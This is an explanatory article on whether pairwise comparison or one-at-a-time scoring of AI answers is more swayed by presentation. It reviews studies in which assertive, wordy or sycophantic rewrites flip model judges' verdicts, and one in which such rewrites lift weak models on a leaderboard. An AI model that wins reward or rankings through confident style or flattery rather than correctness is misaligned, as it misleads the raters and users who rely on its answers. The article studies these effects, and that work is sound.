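# Comparing Answers Side by Side or Scoring Them One at a Time: Which Format Is More Swayed by Presentation

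## The two rating formats and how presentation can mislead them

Pairwise comparison and absolute scoring are the two main ways to collect judgments of AI models' answers. In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better, sometimes with the option of a tie. In absolute scoring, the rater judges each answer on its own, with a verdict such as 5 out of 7 or "incorrect". The rater may be a paid annotator, a member of the public, or a model judge, which is a language model that rates answers in place of a person. Developers use these judgments to train and rank models.

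Raters who cannot easily check an answer's facts may judge it by its length, confident tone and neat layout, even when it is wrong. Researchers disagree about which format makes this worse. Some think a rater who scores an answer alone has less reason to dwell on style than one who is looking for a difference between two. Others think comparison reveals errors that go unnoticed in a single answer. A third view, from the psychology of judgment, is that the result depends on what a rater can judge without a comparison.

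### What raters do

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) used both formats to rate the same set of answers. In the pairwise comparisons, raters chose "response 1", "response 2" or "equal". In the absolute scoring, they gave each response a whole number from 1 to 7, independently of the others. The instructions listed the same criteria for both tasks (accuracy, coherence, harmlessness and the rater's own judgment), so only the format differed.

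A comparison can also record how strongly a rater prefers one answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a five-point scale from "A far better" to "B far better", with a tie in the middle. An eight-point scale from early work at the AI company Anthropic has no midpoint, so raters must choose one answer. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a winner and a loser before training.

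A Likert rating gives a single answer an absolute score on a short ordered scale, such as 1 to 7. (Practitioners also call graded comparisons "Likert scales", but there the number describes a pair of answers.) Lambert's example scale for single answers has five steps, from 5 for "correct, clear, and notably helpful" down to 1 for incorrect or unhelpful. The scale combines correctness and clarity in one number. A very clear but only partly correct answer fits none of the steps, so the rater has to decide alone how much the clarity makes up for the mistake.

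Pass-fail rating reduces the scale to two values, usually "correct" and "incorrect" when a task has a checkable result. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply also offer two values, but the criterion is vaguer.

In rubric scoring, the rater awards points for each criterion on a list and adds them up. Lambert reprints instructions for a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria per question, with weights of 1 to 5 for things the answer should contain and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. The instructions allow a criterion for conciseness where brevity matters. A rubric can therefore reward style openly or leave it out, which a single overall score cannot do.

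### What the labels are for

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to score answers, using labels from raters. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, or use the scores to pick among finished answers. Bansal and colleagues, for example, generated 64 candidates per prompt and kept the one their reward model scored highest. The reward model learns to give higher scores to whatever the raters favoured, knowingly or not. Lambert lists wordiness, formatting habits and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily) among the biases in preference data, and warns that such biases easily pass to the final model. He also points out that the "chosen" answer in a pair is only the better of the two, and often isn't correct.

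Comparisons are also used to rank models. On the public website Arena, visitors vote between two answers, and these votes determine its leaderboard of AI models, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that every major lab uses Arena and that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. Companies also run comparisons privately. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model from the company Cohere, measures models by their win rate against a fixed competitor, which is wins plus half the ties, divided by all comparisons. A model with 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses scores 50%.

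### Seeing answers together and judging them relatively

Pairwise and absolute rating differ both in whether the rater sees the answers together and in whether the verdict is relative. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, a review of psychological experiments, treat these as separate choices, which they call evaluation mode and evaluation scale. The mode is joint when people see several options at once and separate when they see one at a time. The scale is the kind of response the experimenter asks for, such as which option to accept or what price to pay.

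In one experiment from the review, participants imagined hiring a programmer. Some saw two candidates and others saw only one, but everyone gave an absolute response by naming a salary. Whether participants saw the candidates together or alone was enough to reverse which one got the higher offer. How people respond can also matter by itself. Nowlis and Simonson, whose work the review discusses, showed all their participants several products at once and asked some to choose and others to rate. The choosers leaned towards cheap brands and the raters towards expensive ones.

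Everyday practice rarely separates the number of options a rater sees from the kind of judgment the rater makes, because choosing between two options requires seeing both. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) separated them by testing three of the four possible combinations. The same professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and picked the better of two without marking errors.

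| | Relative verdict | Absolute verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint viewing** | The rater sees both answers and picks the better one: ordinary pairwise comparison, as in the relative ranking task of Song and colleagues | The rater sees both answers and gives each its own score, as in their side-by-side error marking |
| **Separate viewing** | The rater reads one answer, then the other without the first in view, and says from memory which was better (rare) | The rater sees one answer and scores it: ordinary absolute scoring, as in their one-at-a-time error marking |

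Scoring two answers while both are visible is more common than one would expect from the debate. Annotators for *Command A* scored each of two answers from 1 to 5 before stating a preference. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like AI text sounds in 47 languages, gave a model judge both answers and asked it to grade each one. It calls this set-up "pairwise", although each answer receives an absolute grade. Such scores still depend on the other answer shown. *SAM Audio* (2025), which evaluated an audio model with human annotators, found that an output received lower scores when it appeared beside a better one.

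For people, separate viewing is also a matter of degree. A rater who scores a second answer may remember the first, so Hsee and colleagues count viewing as purely separate only when different people see different options. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of model judges for translation, notes that human evaluations commonly show the same annotator several translations of one source, which makes the evaluations implicitly side by side. A model judge is easier to isolate. In that study's main set-up, each call to the judge contained one translation and nothing from earlier calls. "Absolute scoring" can therefore mean rather different conditions for a person and a model.

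### Presentation features, reliability and validity

A presentation feature is a property of an answer, such as length, tone or formatting, that can change while correctness stays the same. A presentation effect is the change in a verdict caused by such a feature alone. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) define this effect formally for model judges. They rewrite an answer *y* as *y_f*, adding a "distractor feature" *f* that leaves its quality on the stated criterion unchanged. If the judge evaluates *y_f* differently from *y*, the feature has distracted the judge. They consider three such features: assertive phrasing, wordiness and sycophancy. Arena tracks simpler features in its votes, namely answer length and the number of headers, bold passages and lists.

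What counts as presentation depends on the judging criterion. One of the test sets that Tripathi and colleagues use contains prompts that require exactly three paragraphs, certain keywords and bullet points, and the judge checks whether the answer complied. Bullet points are part of the substance in that test set, although Arena counts them as style. An answer may also be longer because it contains more correct information, so a preference for longer answers is evidence of a presentation effect only when correctness and useful content are equal.

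The reliability of labels is how closely repeated or independent judgments agree. Their validity is how closely the judgments track what they are meant to measure, which in this debate is mainly correctness. Suppose ten raters each check an answer stating that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon, a widespread but false belief. All ten mark it correct, and do so again a month later. Their judgments of this item are perfectly reliable but have no validity.

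A shared taste for confident prose would have the same result, and would also raise agreement between raters. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth human rater's pairwise choices with the majority verdict of three others and found 62.7% agreement, with half credit where only one side had called a tie. The language model GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 60.5%. Neither figure measures how often the majority was right.

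### Noise, presentation effects and strictness

Random noise moves scores in no consistent direction. For example, a rater might misread a line, or give the same answer a 4 one day and a 5 the next. Averaging many judgments reduces this noise, but it doesn't remove a presentation effect, which moves scores in a consistent direction. If length adds half a point to every rater's score, it also adds half a point to the average, however many raters there are.

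Two raters may see the same merits in an answer but differ in strictness, drawing the line between a 3 and a 4, or between pass and fail, in different places. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their use of the extreme scores, 1 and 5, ranged from 10% to 81% of items. These differences don't affect the order of two answers if one person scores both with the same strictness, but they can change it if a strict rater scores one answer and a lenient rater scores the other. To guard against this, Song and colleagues gave all translations of a document to the same three annotators and rescaled each annotator's error scores to a common range.

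Pairwise comparison avoids most of this problem because the same person judges both answers, but raters differ in how large a difference they require before naming a winner. In the aesthetic study, raters who made comparisons called between 0% and 25.7% of them ties.

A wide spread in scores does not reveal its cause. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in PRISM, a collection of human ratings of AI conversations, received ratings across the entire scale. Either noise or differences in raters' strictness could produce that spread. The paper suggests asking raters the same question again to find inconsistent items, and shuffling the order of items to find order effects. Repeating a question would not expose a stable preference for long answers, because the rater would show it both times. Detecting that preference requires changing the length of an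 answer while holding the rest fixed. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the standard training method treats disagreement between raters as noise around a fixed preference and does not account for systematic shifts in the raters themselves.

### From choices to scores, and from scores to choices

Comparisons yield winners, whereas a leaderboard or a reward model needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons. It gives each answer (or each competing AI model) a score and assumes that

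P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)),

where *a* and *b* are the scores of A and B and exp is the exponential function. With equal scores the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

Lambert stresses that only the difference between the scores matters. Adding the same constant to all of them changes no probability. The formula gives the same probability for two excellent answers with scores of 11 and 10 as for two poor ones with scores of 1 and 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore calls a reward model trained on comparisons a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute value.

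*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the model assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C; that a single number sums up an answer's quality; and that the rater's identity makes no difference. The guide adds that real data often violate these assumptions. The single-number assumption matters most for presentation, because a win raises an answer's score by the same amount whether the answer won for its polish or for being right. Arena addresses this by adding length and formatting to the equation as variables with their own scores.

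Two answers' absolute scores give an implied preference for the answer with the higher score, or an implied tie if the scores are equal. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a response scored 5, which ranks above one scored 4. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses the same rule as a fallback for one of its model judges, which grades each answer from 1 to 5.

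Converting two scores into a preference loses information. Scores of 7 and 1 imply the same preference as 5 and 4, and two answers that score 2 tie just as two that score 7 do, so the original scores can't be recovered from the preference. The preference is also a researcher's later inference rather than a rater's choice, and the two scores behind it may have come from different people on different days.

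### One pair of answers in four formats

In an invented example, a user asks whether 1900 was a leap year. It was not, because years that end a century are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

Answer A is short, hedged and correct: "I don't think so. Century years usually have to be divisible by 400, and 1900 isn't."

Answer B opens with "Yes, 1900 was definitely a leap year" and continues for four paragraphs with headings. It covers the Earth's orbit of about 365¼ days, Julius Caesar's calendar reform, and the fact that 1900 divided by 4 is exactly 475. Nearly every sentence is true, but the conclusion is wrong because it relies on an incomplete rule.

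Suppose one rater knows the century rule, and another has never heard of it and judges answers by their polish. Under the rubric, an answer earns 5 points for stating that 1900 was not a leap year, 3 for the rule about years divisible by 400, and 1 for historical background. It loses 2 points for applying the four-year rule without its exception. The raters see one answer at a time, except in the pairwise comparison. The entries below are hypothetical and show the kind of record each format produces.

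| Format | Rater who knows the rule | Rater who goes by polish |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | A is better | B is better |
| Likert rating, 1 to 7 | A 6, B 2 (implies A) | A 4, B 6 (implies B) |
| Pass-fail rating | A correct, B incorrect (implies A) | Both correct (implies a tie) |
| Rubric scoring | A 8, B −1 (implies A) | A 8, B −1 (implies A) |

The second rater passes both answers even though they contradict each other, and may never notice the contradiction when viewing them separately. The rubric helps this rater only because its author knew the rule and wrote it down. If the author had shared the mistake, or had given most of the points for background, both raters would have scored B higher. Strict grading can also hide the difference between the answers. A rater who knows the rule but passes only full explanations would fail both A and B, so the pass-fail labels would show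 a tie between a right answer and a wrong one. On the 1-to-7 scale, the same rater might give A a 4 and B a 1, which still ranks A higher.

The pairwise entry for the second rater is the least certain in the table. Someone who reads the two answers together learns from A that there is a rule about 400, and may then wonder why B omits it. But they also see how thin and unsure A looks beside B's four confident paragraphs.

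## The view that scoring answers one at a time resists presentation

On this view, style gets much of its influence from comparison itself. Suppose a rater has to choose between two answers that make the same points without obvious mistakes, but one has a much more confident tone. Tone is the easiest difference to find, so the rater may choose by it. A rater who sees only one of the answers can only judge it against the criterion, and an answer that meets the criterion should score well in either tone.

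Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) illustrate the mechanism in *The Comparative Trap* with a job interview. An interviewer must choose Alice or Bob as a research engineer. Bob may be the stronger engineer, but Alice speaks more fluently, and an interviewer comparing them side by side may choose her for that alone. Jeong and colleagues cite psychological research, mostly from the 1970s, in which people facing complicated choices attended to only part of the information. They suspect that language models do something similar. Their experiments tested models and don't show whether human raters of AI answers behave this way.

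### Rewriting the losing answer

Tripathi and colleagues ran the most direct test. They write *R*(*y* | *x*, *p*) for a judge's verdict on an answer *y* to a prompt *x* under the criterion *p*. The judge shows "distracted evaluation" if the restyled but equally good answer *y_f* gets a different verdict:

R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p).

A second condition covers answers of unequal quality. Here the judge goes wrong if it places a worse answer that has the feature above a better answer that lacks it:

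R(y_high | x, p) < R(y_low+f | x, p).

A language model produced three kinds of rewrite. The assertive version had to sound authoritative, decisive and persuasive. The wordy version had to be dense academic prose with advanced vocabulary and intricate sentences, so it tests academic language at least as much as length. The "sycophantic" version had to be exceptionally polite, accommodating and encouraging, which is milder than agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion. In all three, the model had to keep facts and figures unchanged and leave any mistakes in place.

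Tripathi and colleagues then applied these rewrites to MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with answers from six models of the GPT-4 generation or older. The judges were four open models, a small and a large version of both Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, rewrote only the losing answer, and asked the judge again. They counted a flip if the rewritten answer now won. In the pairwise format, the judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers combined the two results. In the absolute format, the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, and the researchers inferred its preference from the scores.

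About 35% of the pairwise verdicts flipped, compared with 9% of the absolute ones. Larger judges did no better than smaller ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had the highest flip rate for any judge and rewrite, 42.5%, when it compared assertive answers.

The three rewrites differ a good deal, but their average pairwise flip rates are within one percentage point of each other, so some flips may come from rewriting itself. The rewriter, OpenAI's o3-mini, is a far stronger writer than most of the models whose answers it edited, and it may have smoothed their prose whatever the target style. The flip test can't show how much this matters because it compares the rewrites only with the originals, not with a neutral paraphrase. MT-Bench also has no answer key for most of its questions, so a flip means only that the judge's verdict changed, and the earlier verdict may have been wrong.

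### Equal answers and broken instructions

For a firmer standard of quality, Tripathi and colleagues used their other test set, in which the judge assesses only whether an answer follows formatting rules. Each of its 400 prompts has three rules, and a program can check whether an answer obeys them.

When both answers followed all three, the right verdict was a tie. Separate scores produced one in 85% to 93% of cases. In the pairwise format the judges called a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt offered that option and told them to ignore length. When they did choose, they leaned towards the rewritten answer. (A probability-weighted score, which is what the researchers computed, would rarely come out exactly equal for two answers, so the tie rates presumably rest on rounded scores.)

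| Judge | Flips on MT-Bench, absolute | Flips on MT-Bench, pairwise | Ties on equal answers, absolute | Ties on equal answers, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, also found that two small judges from OpenAI's GPT-4 family kept naming winners between answers they scored almost equally. Each judge compared each of 29 pairs of good answers 50 times and scored every answer 50 times on a ten-point scale. The average gap between the two scores in a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. On average, about one verdict in seven differed from the judge's majority verdict for that pair. Yagubyan concludes that a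 forced choice can make a weak or nonexistent preference look stronger. However, the answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for the scores to differ.

Tripathi and colleagues next tested answers of unequal quality. For each prompt, they kept one answer that followed all three instructions and produced others that broke one, two or three of them. The two large judges mostly ranked the fully compliant answer first in both formats, especially when the other answer broke several instructions. The researchers then made the noncompliant answers assertive. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply when those answers broke one or two instructions, while the accuracy of the separate scores barely changed. This is the most telling result in the paper because each comparison has a right answer and the judges are told the criterion.

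They also checked whether a developer could exploit the effect to climb a leaderboard. They converted the absolute scores on MT-Bench into wins and losses, then calculated Elo ratings, which rank competitors by wins and losses, for both formats. Next they rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models (GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B) to sound assertive and recalculated the ratings. All three models climbed considerably in the pairwise ranking, while the ranking from absolute scores changed less.

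However, that second ranking initially placed GPT-4 in the bottom three of the six models, although most people at the time considered it the strongest. A leaderboard that ranks GPT-4 that low isn't a good one, even if it may be hard to manipulate.

### Deceptive pairs and ordinary pairs

Jeong and colleagues compared the formats on two human-labeled sets of answers. LLMBar-Adversarial has 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks impressive but departs from it. The second set is 1,131 human judgments of ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. The judge either picked the better answer or scored each one separately. The table gives the percentage of cases where its preference matched the human label.

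| Judge | Deceptive pairs, absolute | Deceptive pairs, pairwise | Ordinary pairs, absolute | Ordinary pairs, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Separate scoring was more accurate than comparison on the deceptive pairs with every judge in the table, and comparison was more accurate on the ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50% on the deceptive pairs, since the human labels there allow no ties. GPT-3.5 did clearly worse than guessing when it compared answers, so the polished answers were misleading it. When it scored them separately, it did about as well as guessing, so it no longer favoured the bad answers but could hardly recognise the good ones.

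The advantage also shrank as the judges improved, from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o. On ordinary pairs, GPT-4o did 17 points worse when it scored answers one at a time than when it compared them. Someone who expected mostly ordinary answers would need a strong reason to score them one at a time.

Part of the disadvantage of scoring answers one at a time comes from ties. On MT-Bench, Jeong and colleagues used whole-number scores and counted two answers with the same score as tied. They therefore also tested 358 chat pairs that were all labeled with a winner, using probability-weighted scores that can separate close answers. Comparison still did better for all four judges, by 4 to 12 points.

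The advantage on deceptive pairs wasn't uniform either. On the set's 47 pairs built around unhelpful answers that GPT-4 had written, GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with separate scores (38%) than with comparisons (40%).

To find out why comparison failed, Jeong and colleagues had the judge describe each answer's strengths and weaknesses before choosing. They then read 100 explanations that had ended in the wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaws in the answer it then chose. So when comparison failed, the judge had often identified the flaws but given them too little weight.

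In other cases, the explanation did not mention the flaw at all. One instruction was to illustrate artificial intelligence with an example. The first answer listed applications in cars, medicine and finance, and the second described a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. GPT-3.5 compared them and chose the list for its breadth. Jeong and colleagues' PRePair procedure requires the model to analyse each answer separately before choosing. With this procedure, GPT-3.5 pointed out that the instruction called for one example and chose the vacuum cleaner.

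The researchers got the count of 64 by interpreting the explanations themselves, and they did not do a comparable count for wrong verdicts from separate scores. A model's explanation also may not reveal what caused its choice.

### Robust, or merely insensitive?

The main objection to this view is that absolute scores are steady because they are too coarse to register most differences between answers. If a judge gives almost every decent answer a 6, an assertive rewrite will seldom change the score, but neither will a real improvement. This could explain both of Tripathi's headline numbers. A flip requires one score to overtake another, which rarely happens when scores hardly move, and a judge that gives everything a 6 will also give equal scores to answers of equal quality.

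*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of model judges that compare answers, treats a tie between equivalent answers as a sign that the judge has resisted a bias, but a tie between answers that differ moderately in quality as a sign that it has lost some of its ability to tell better answers from worse ones.

Evidence for the objection comes from *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models that judge the quality of recorded speech. The researchers changed one property of a recording at a time. When they raised the volume by 6 decibels, all five of the judges that could compare recordings favoured the louder version, which won 58% of the time on average, with a tie counted as half a win. Separate scores mostly did not show this preference. One judge, SQ-LLM, gave the louder and original recordings identical scores on its five-point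 scale, yet the louder one won 59% of its comparisons. When the researchers added a second of silence to each end of a recording, another judge, UniSRM, gave the same score in 86% of cases, but the version with added silence won only 7% of direct comparisons.

The five judges also preferred fuller sentences to concise ones with the same meaning, by 71% to 29%. Human listeners were nearly evenly split, at 55%, so the models favored fuller sentences more than people did. When the judges scored sentences separately, they showed no consistent preference for fuller ones.

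These results have two possible explanations. The judge may already prefer loud or wordy speech when scoring one recording at a time, but a short scale may be too coarse to record it. Or the preference may arise only once the judge hears both recordings. Huo and colleagues allow for both, since they describe comparison as exposing small differences and also as making irrelevant ones more decisive. Either way, separate scores carry less of the bias, so the practical result is similar for someone collecting labels. But if the coarse scale is why the bias doesn't show, a finer scale would bring it back into the scores. A stronger cue can also affect scores on a coarse scale. When actors read the same sentence in a neutral, happy, sad or angry voice, the separate scores of four out of five judges changed significantly.

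Coarse scores can also lose a lot of real information about text. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to score chatbot answers from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different numbers, and 60% of 7,000 pairs tied. In 3,662 of the tied pairs, one answer had a higher score in the dataset's own reference ratings. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly, it picked that one 78.5% of the time, and 94% of the time when the difference was large. The reference ratings measure general quality, not factual correctness, and may themselves reward presentation, but style is unlikely to account for all the differences that the single scores missed.

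Tripathi's test with broken instructions is the best reply to the objection that absolute scores are merely insensitive. The scores ranked the obedient answer above the disobedient one, and still did so after the disobedient one was made assertive, so in this setting they responded to quality but not to tone. However, errors such as a missing keyword or a wrong number of paragraphs are easy to find for a judge that checks for them, and checking requires only the prompt and the answer. The result may not extend to factual accuracy, such as whether a historical claim is true, which Tripathi and colleagues did not test.

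Another 2026 study suggests that separate scores can miss many differences between answers yet rarely rank the worse answer higher. *PersEvalBench* (2026) has 403 pairs in which one answer makes appropriate use of what the model knows about the user and the other doesn't. Five model judges scored the answers separately from 1 to 5. The better answer got the higher score in 63.0% of pairs, and 35.9% were ties, which leaves about 1% in the wrong order. When the judges compared the answers directly, they were right 89.0% of the time and wrong 11% of the time. Separate scores were less reliable in Landesberg's data. When GPT-5 gave two answers different scores, those scores agreed with the reference only 75% of the time.

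How well a single score separates stronger answers from weaker ones also depends on what the judge can compare the answer with. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had recent models, among them GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, grade answers to open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. When the rubric included the official answer, he found no sign that the judges favoured longer answers. On twelve of the questions, removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. When he removed the official answer too, scores rose by 7 percentage points, the judges agreed less, and the typical spread between stronger and weaker answers shrank by about a third. The proposed mechanism assumes that the judge has a clear criterion for scoring a lone answer. Without one, the judge tends to give the flat, generous scores that the objection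 describes.

Reward models can test the coarse-scale explanation because they score each answer alone but on a continuous scale, where ties almost never occur. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs with a known better answer, added a surface feature to the worse one and, for most features, toned it down in the better one. Across seven reward models, between 11% and 27% of originally correct verdicts became wrong overall. Assertive tone alone overturned between 6% and 28%, and attractive formatting between 20% and 50%. Scoring answers alone therefore did not make these models immune to presentation. They are an imperfect test of the format, though, because developers train them on people's preferences between pairs, and they may have learned to favor formatting from those comparisons. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive wording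 also influenced a prompted judge's assessment of mathematics answers in both formats.

Separate scoring is at a disadvantage when two answers share a surface feature. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that scores from model judges and reward models shift considerably with the language of the answer. The order of two answers in the same language remained mostly correct, because the shift affected both. The same should hold for any shared feature. If both answers are long, length gives neither an advantage, but it can still raise or lower each one's score. Tripathi and colleagues always changed one answer and left the other alone, so their tests could not reveal this weakness.

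### Newer judges

The four judges in Tripathi's study date from 2024, and the researchers left out GPT models, partly because those models strongly favoured answers in a particular position. Jeong and colleagues published in November 2025, but their strongest judge was GPT-4o from August 2024. Work from 2026 covers newer models, though most of it tests only one of the two formats.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how much 21 judges preferred longer answers when comparing pairs from MT-Bench. The bias score was below 0.011 for all of them and below 0.005 for 17. The paper describes this as a large drop from the effects reported in 2023, but cautions that it used one set of instructions and one way of measuring length. If judges comparing answers side by side no longer favor longer ones much, scoring answers one at a time has little length bias left to correct.

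Zhou and colleagues' results on tone support the same conclusion. An assertive rewrite overturned 35% of GPT-3.5's correct pairwise verdicts, close to the average flip rate in Tripathi's study. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi K2, it overturned between 6% and 12%. Tripathi's older judges flipped at about that rate when they scored answers separately, although the two studies used different answers and counted flips differently.

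The improvement is uneven, and length still overturned 30% of o4-mini's correct verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three of its five judges, including Llama, clearly preferred padded answers, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. All five usually chose the longer answer when the short one was incomplete, so the judges that chose against padding weren't simply choosing the shorter answer. Because models differ this much, switching judges may reduce a presentation effect as much as switching formats.

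## The view that comparison shows raters what a single score hides

People guessing the weight of a suitcase will give very different figures, but if they lift two suitcases, they will mostly agree on which is heavier. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, use a similar example to explain why many researchers prefer pairwise comparison. The method assumes that people are consistent when they compare things and inconsistent when they judge one thing by itself.

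For AI answers, this view combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that comparison removes noise, because the rater no longer has to decide what a 5 out of 7 means. The other is that a second answer gives the rater information, since it may contradict a mistake that looked fine on its own.

### Thurstone's law

The psychologist Louis Thurstone put the claim about noise into mathematical form in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He assumed that the impression an item makes varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution around an average. A person who compares A and B has one impression of each and picks the item with the stronger one. The item that is weaker on average sometimes wins because it happened to make an unusually strong impression.

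In the law's simplest form, the impressions of all items vary equally and independently. If *a* and *b* are the average impressions of A and B, and σ is the standard deviation (the typical size of the variation), then

P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b) / (σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. The √2 appears because variances add up: the difference between two independent impressions has a variance of σ² + σ² = 2σ². If A's average is one σ higher than B's, A wins 76% of the time. A researcher who observes that 76% can work backwards to the distance between the items without asking anyone for a number. The Bradley–Terry model does nearly the same with a slightly different curve.

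To score an item, the rater must also turn the impression into a number. What a rater means by a 5 may drift over an afternoon. If this step adds an independent error as large as the variation in the impression itself, the better item gets the higher score only 69% of the time, compared with 76% in a direct comparison.

Comparison can do even better when the two impressions share some of their noise. A rater's tiredness or generosity may shift both impressions equally, and the shift then cancels out when the rater compares them. If half the noise variance is shared, the 76% rises to 84%. Jones and Davies make a similar point about strictness, which doesn't show up when a rater only picks A or B.

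However, *a* and *b* are averages of whatever impression the rater goes by, and the formula doesn't tie that impression to correctness. If A is better in substance by half a σ, but polish adds a full σ to the rater's impression of B, A wins only 36% of the time. Halving the noise lowers that to 24%, so a more sensitive comparison makes this rater wrong more often. Less noise helps only if correctness outweighs polish in the rater's impression, or if comparing the answers changes what the rater notices.

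### Where the factor of √2 comes from

A well-known result in signal detection theory, which studies how observers tell a signal from noise, favours comparison. In one task, a listener hears a single stretch of hiss and says whether it contained a faint tone. In another, the listener hears two stretches, knowing that exactly one contains the tone, and says which. An ideal observer is √2, or about 1.41, times as sensitive in the second task.

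d′ is the distance between the average impressions with and without the tone, measured in standard deviations. With two stretches, the observer subtracts the second impression from the first. The difference averages +d′ if the tone came first and −d′ if it came second, so the two averages are 2d′ apart. The difference has a standard deviation of √2, so the distance in standard deviations is 2d′/√2, or √2 × d′. If d′ is 2 and the tone is present half the time in the single-stretch task, the ideal observer is right 84% of the time with one stretch and 92% with two.

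If correctness takes the place of the tone, the result assumes that exactly one of the two AI answers is correct and that the rater knows this. It also assumes that the noise is equal and independent for both answers, that the rater has no bias towards either position, and that they remember the first answer perfectly while reading the second. Raters of long AI answers rarely work under these conditions, and often both answers are right or both are wrong.

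The observer in the two-stretch task has twice as much evidence, and doubling the number of independent observations usually improves precision by a factor of √2. So even under ideal conditions, the result doesn't show that choosing is better than scoring. A rater who scored both answers on a perfectly steady and very fine scale could subtract one score from the other and do just as well. The case for choosing therefore rests on the flaws of real scales, which drift and are often coarse. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5's scores were so coarse that 60% of pairs tied.

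### How a second answer shows where to check

Even if scores had no noise, comparison could give raters information that a single answer doesn't. For example, a user might ask when a woman first won a Nobel Prize. One answer says that Marie Curie won in 1903, and another says 1911. Curie won prizes in both years, so a rater who sees only the second answer may recognise the date and accept it. A rater who sees both knows that at least one is wrong and that the year needs checking.

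Disagreement between two answers can help a rater find errors. Suppose each answer has an independent 10% chance of giving a wrong date, and two wrong answers never give the same date. The answers will then disagree 19% of the time, and when they do, the chance that a given answer is wrong rises from 10% to about 53%. A rater with time to check only a few facts would find roughly five times as many errors by checking disputed facts as by picking facts at random.

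The cue disappears when both answers contain the same error. If the second answer repeats half of the first one's mistakes, only half of those mistakes will cause a disagreement. The rest may even look more credible because two answers agree on them. This is a real risk when both answers come from the same model, or from models that learned from similar text. The rater still names a winner, and the label doesn't record that both answers were wrong. (Police lineups carry a similar risk, since a witness may pick the closest match when the culprit is absent.)

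A disagreement between two answers doesn't show which one is right. If they give different dates, a rater who can look up the date will settle the matter, but one who can't may choose the answer that sounds more confident. A wrong second answer can also make a rater doubt a correct first one. And if only one answer gives a date, there is no disagreement for the rater to notice. Comparison therefore helps most when raters have the knowledge or time to check the differences they find.

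### Professional translators in three formats

Song and colleagues tested both claims on people in a translation study that used three formats. The study used 377 news passages translated from Chinese into English and 104 translated from English into German. For each language pair, they chose five pairs of translation systems of similar quality, so that the differences would be hard to judge.

Translators marked each error by highlighting the words, naming the type of error and calling it major or minor. A formula then turned the marks into a score. The researchers converted all results into preferences or ties and measured how far the translators agreed using Krippendorff's alpha. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They left out one Chinese–English translator whose marks were far from everyone else's.

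| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, picking the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
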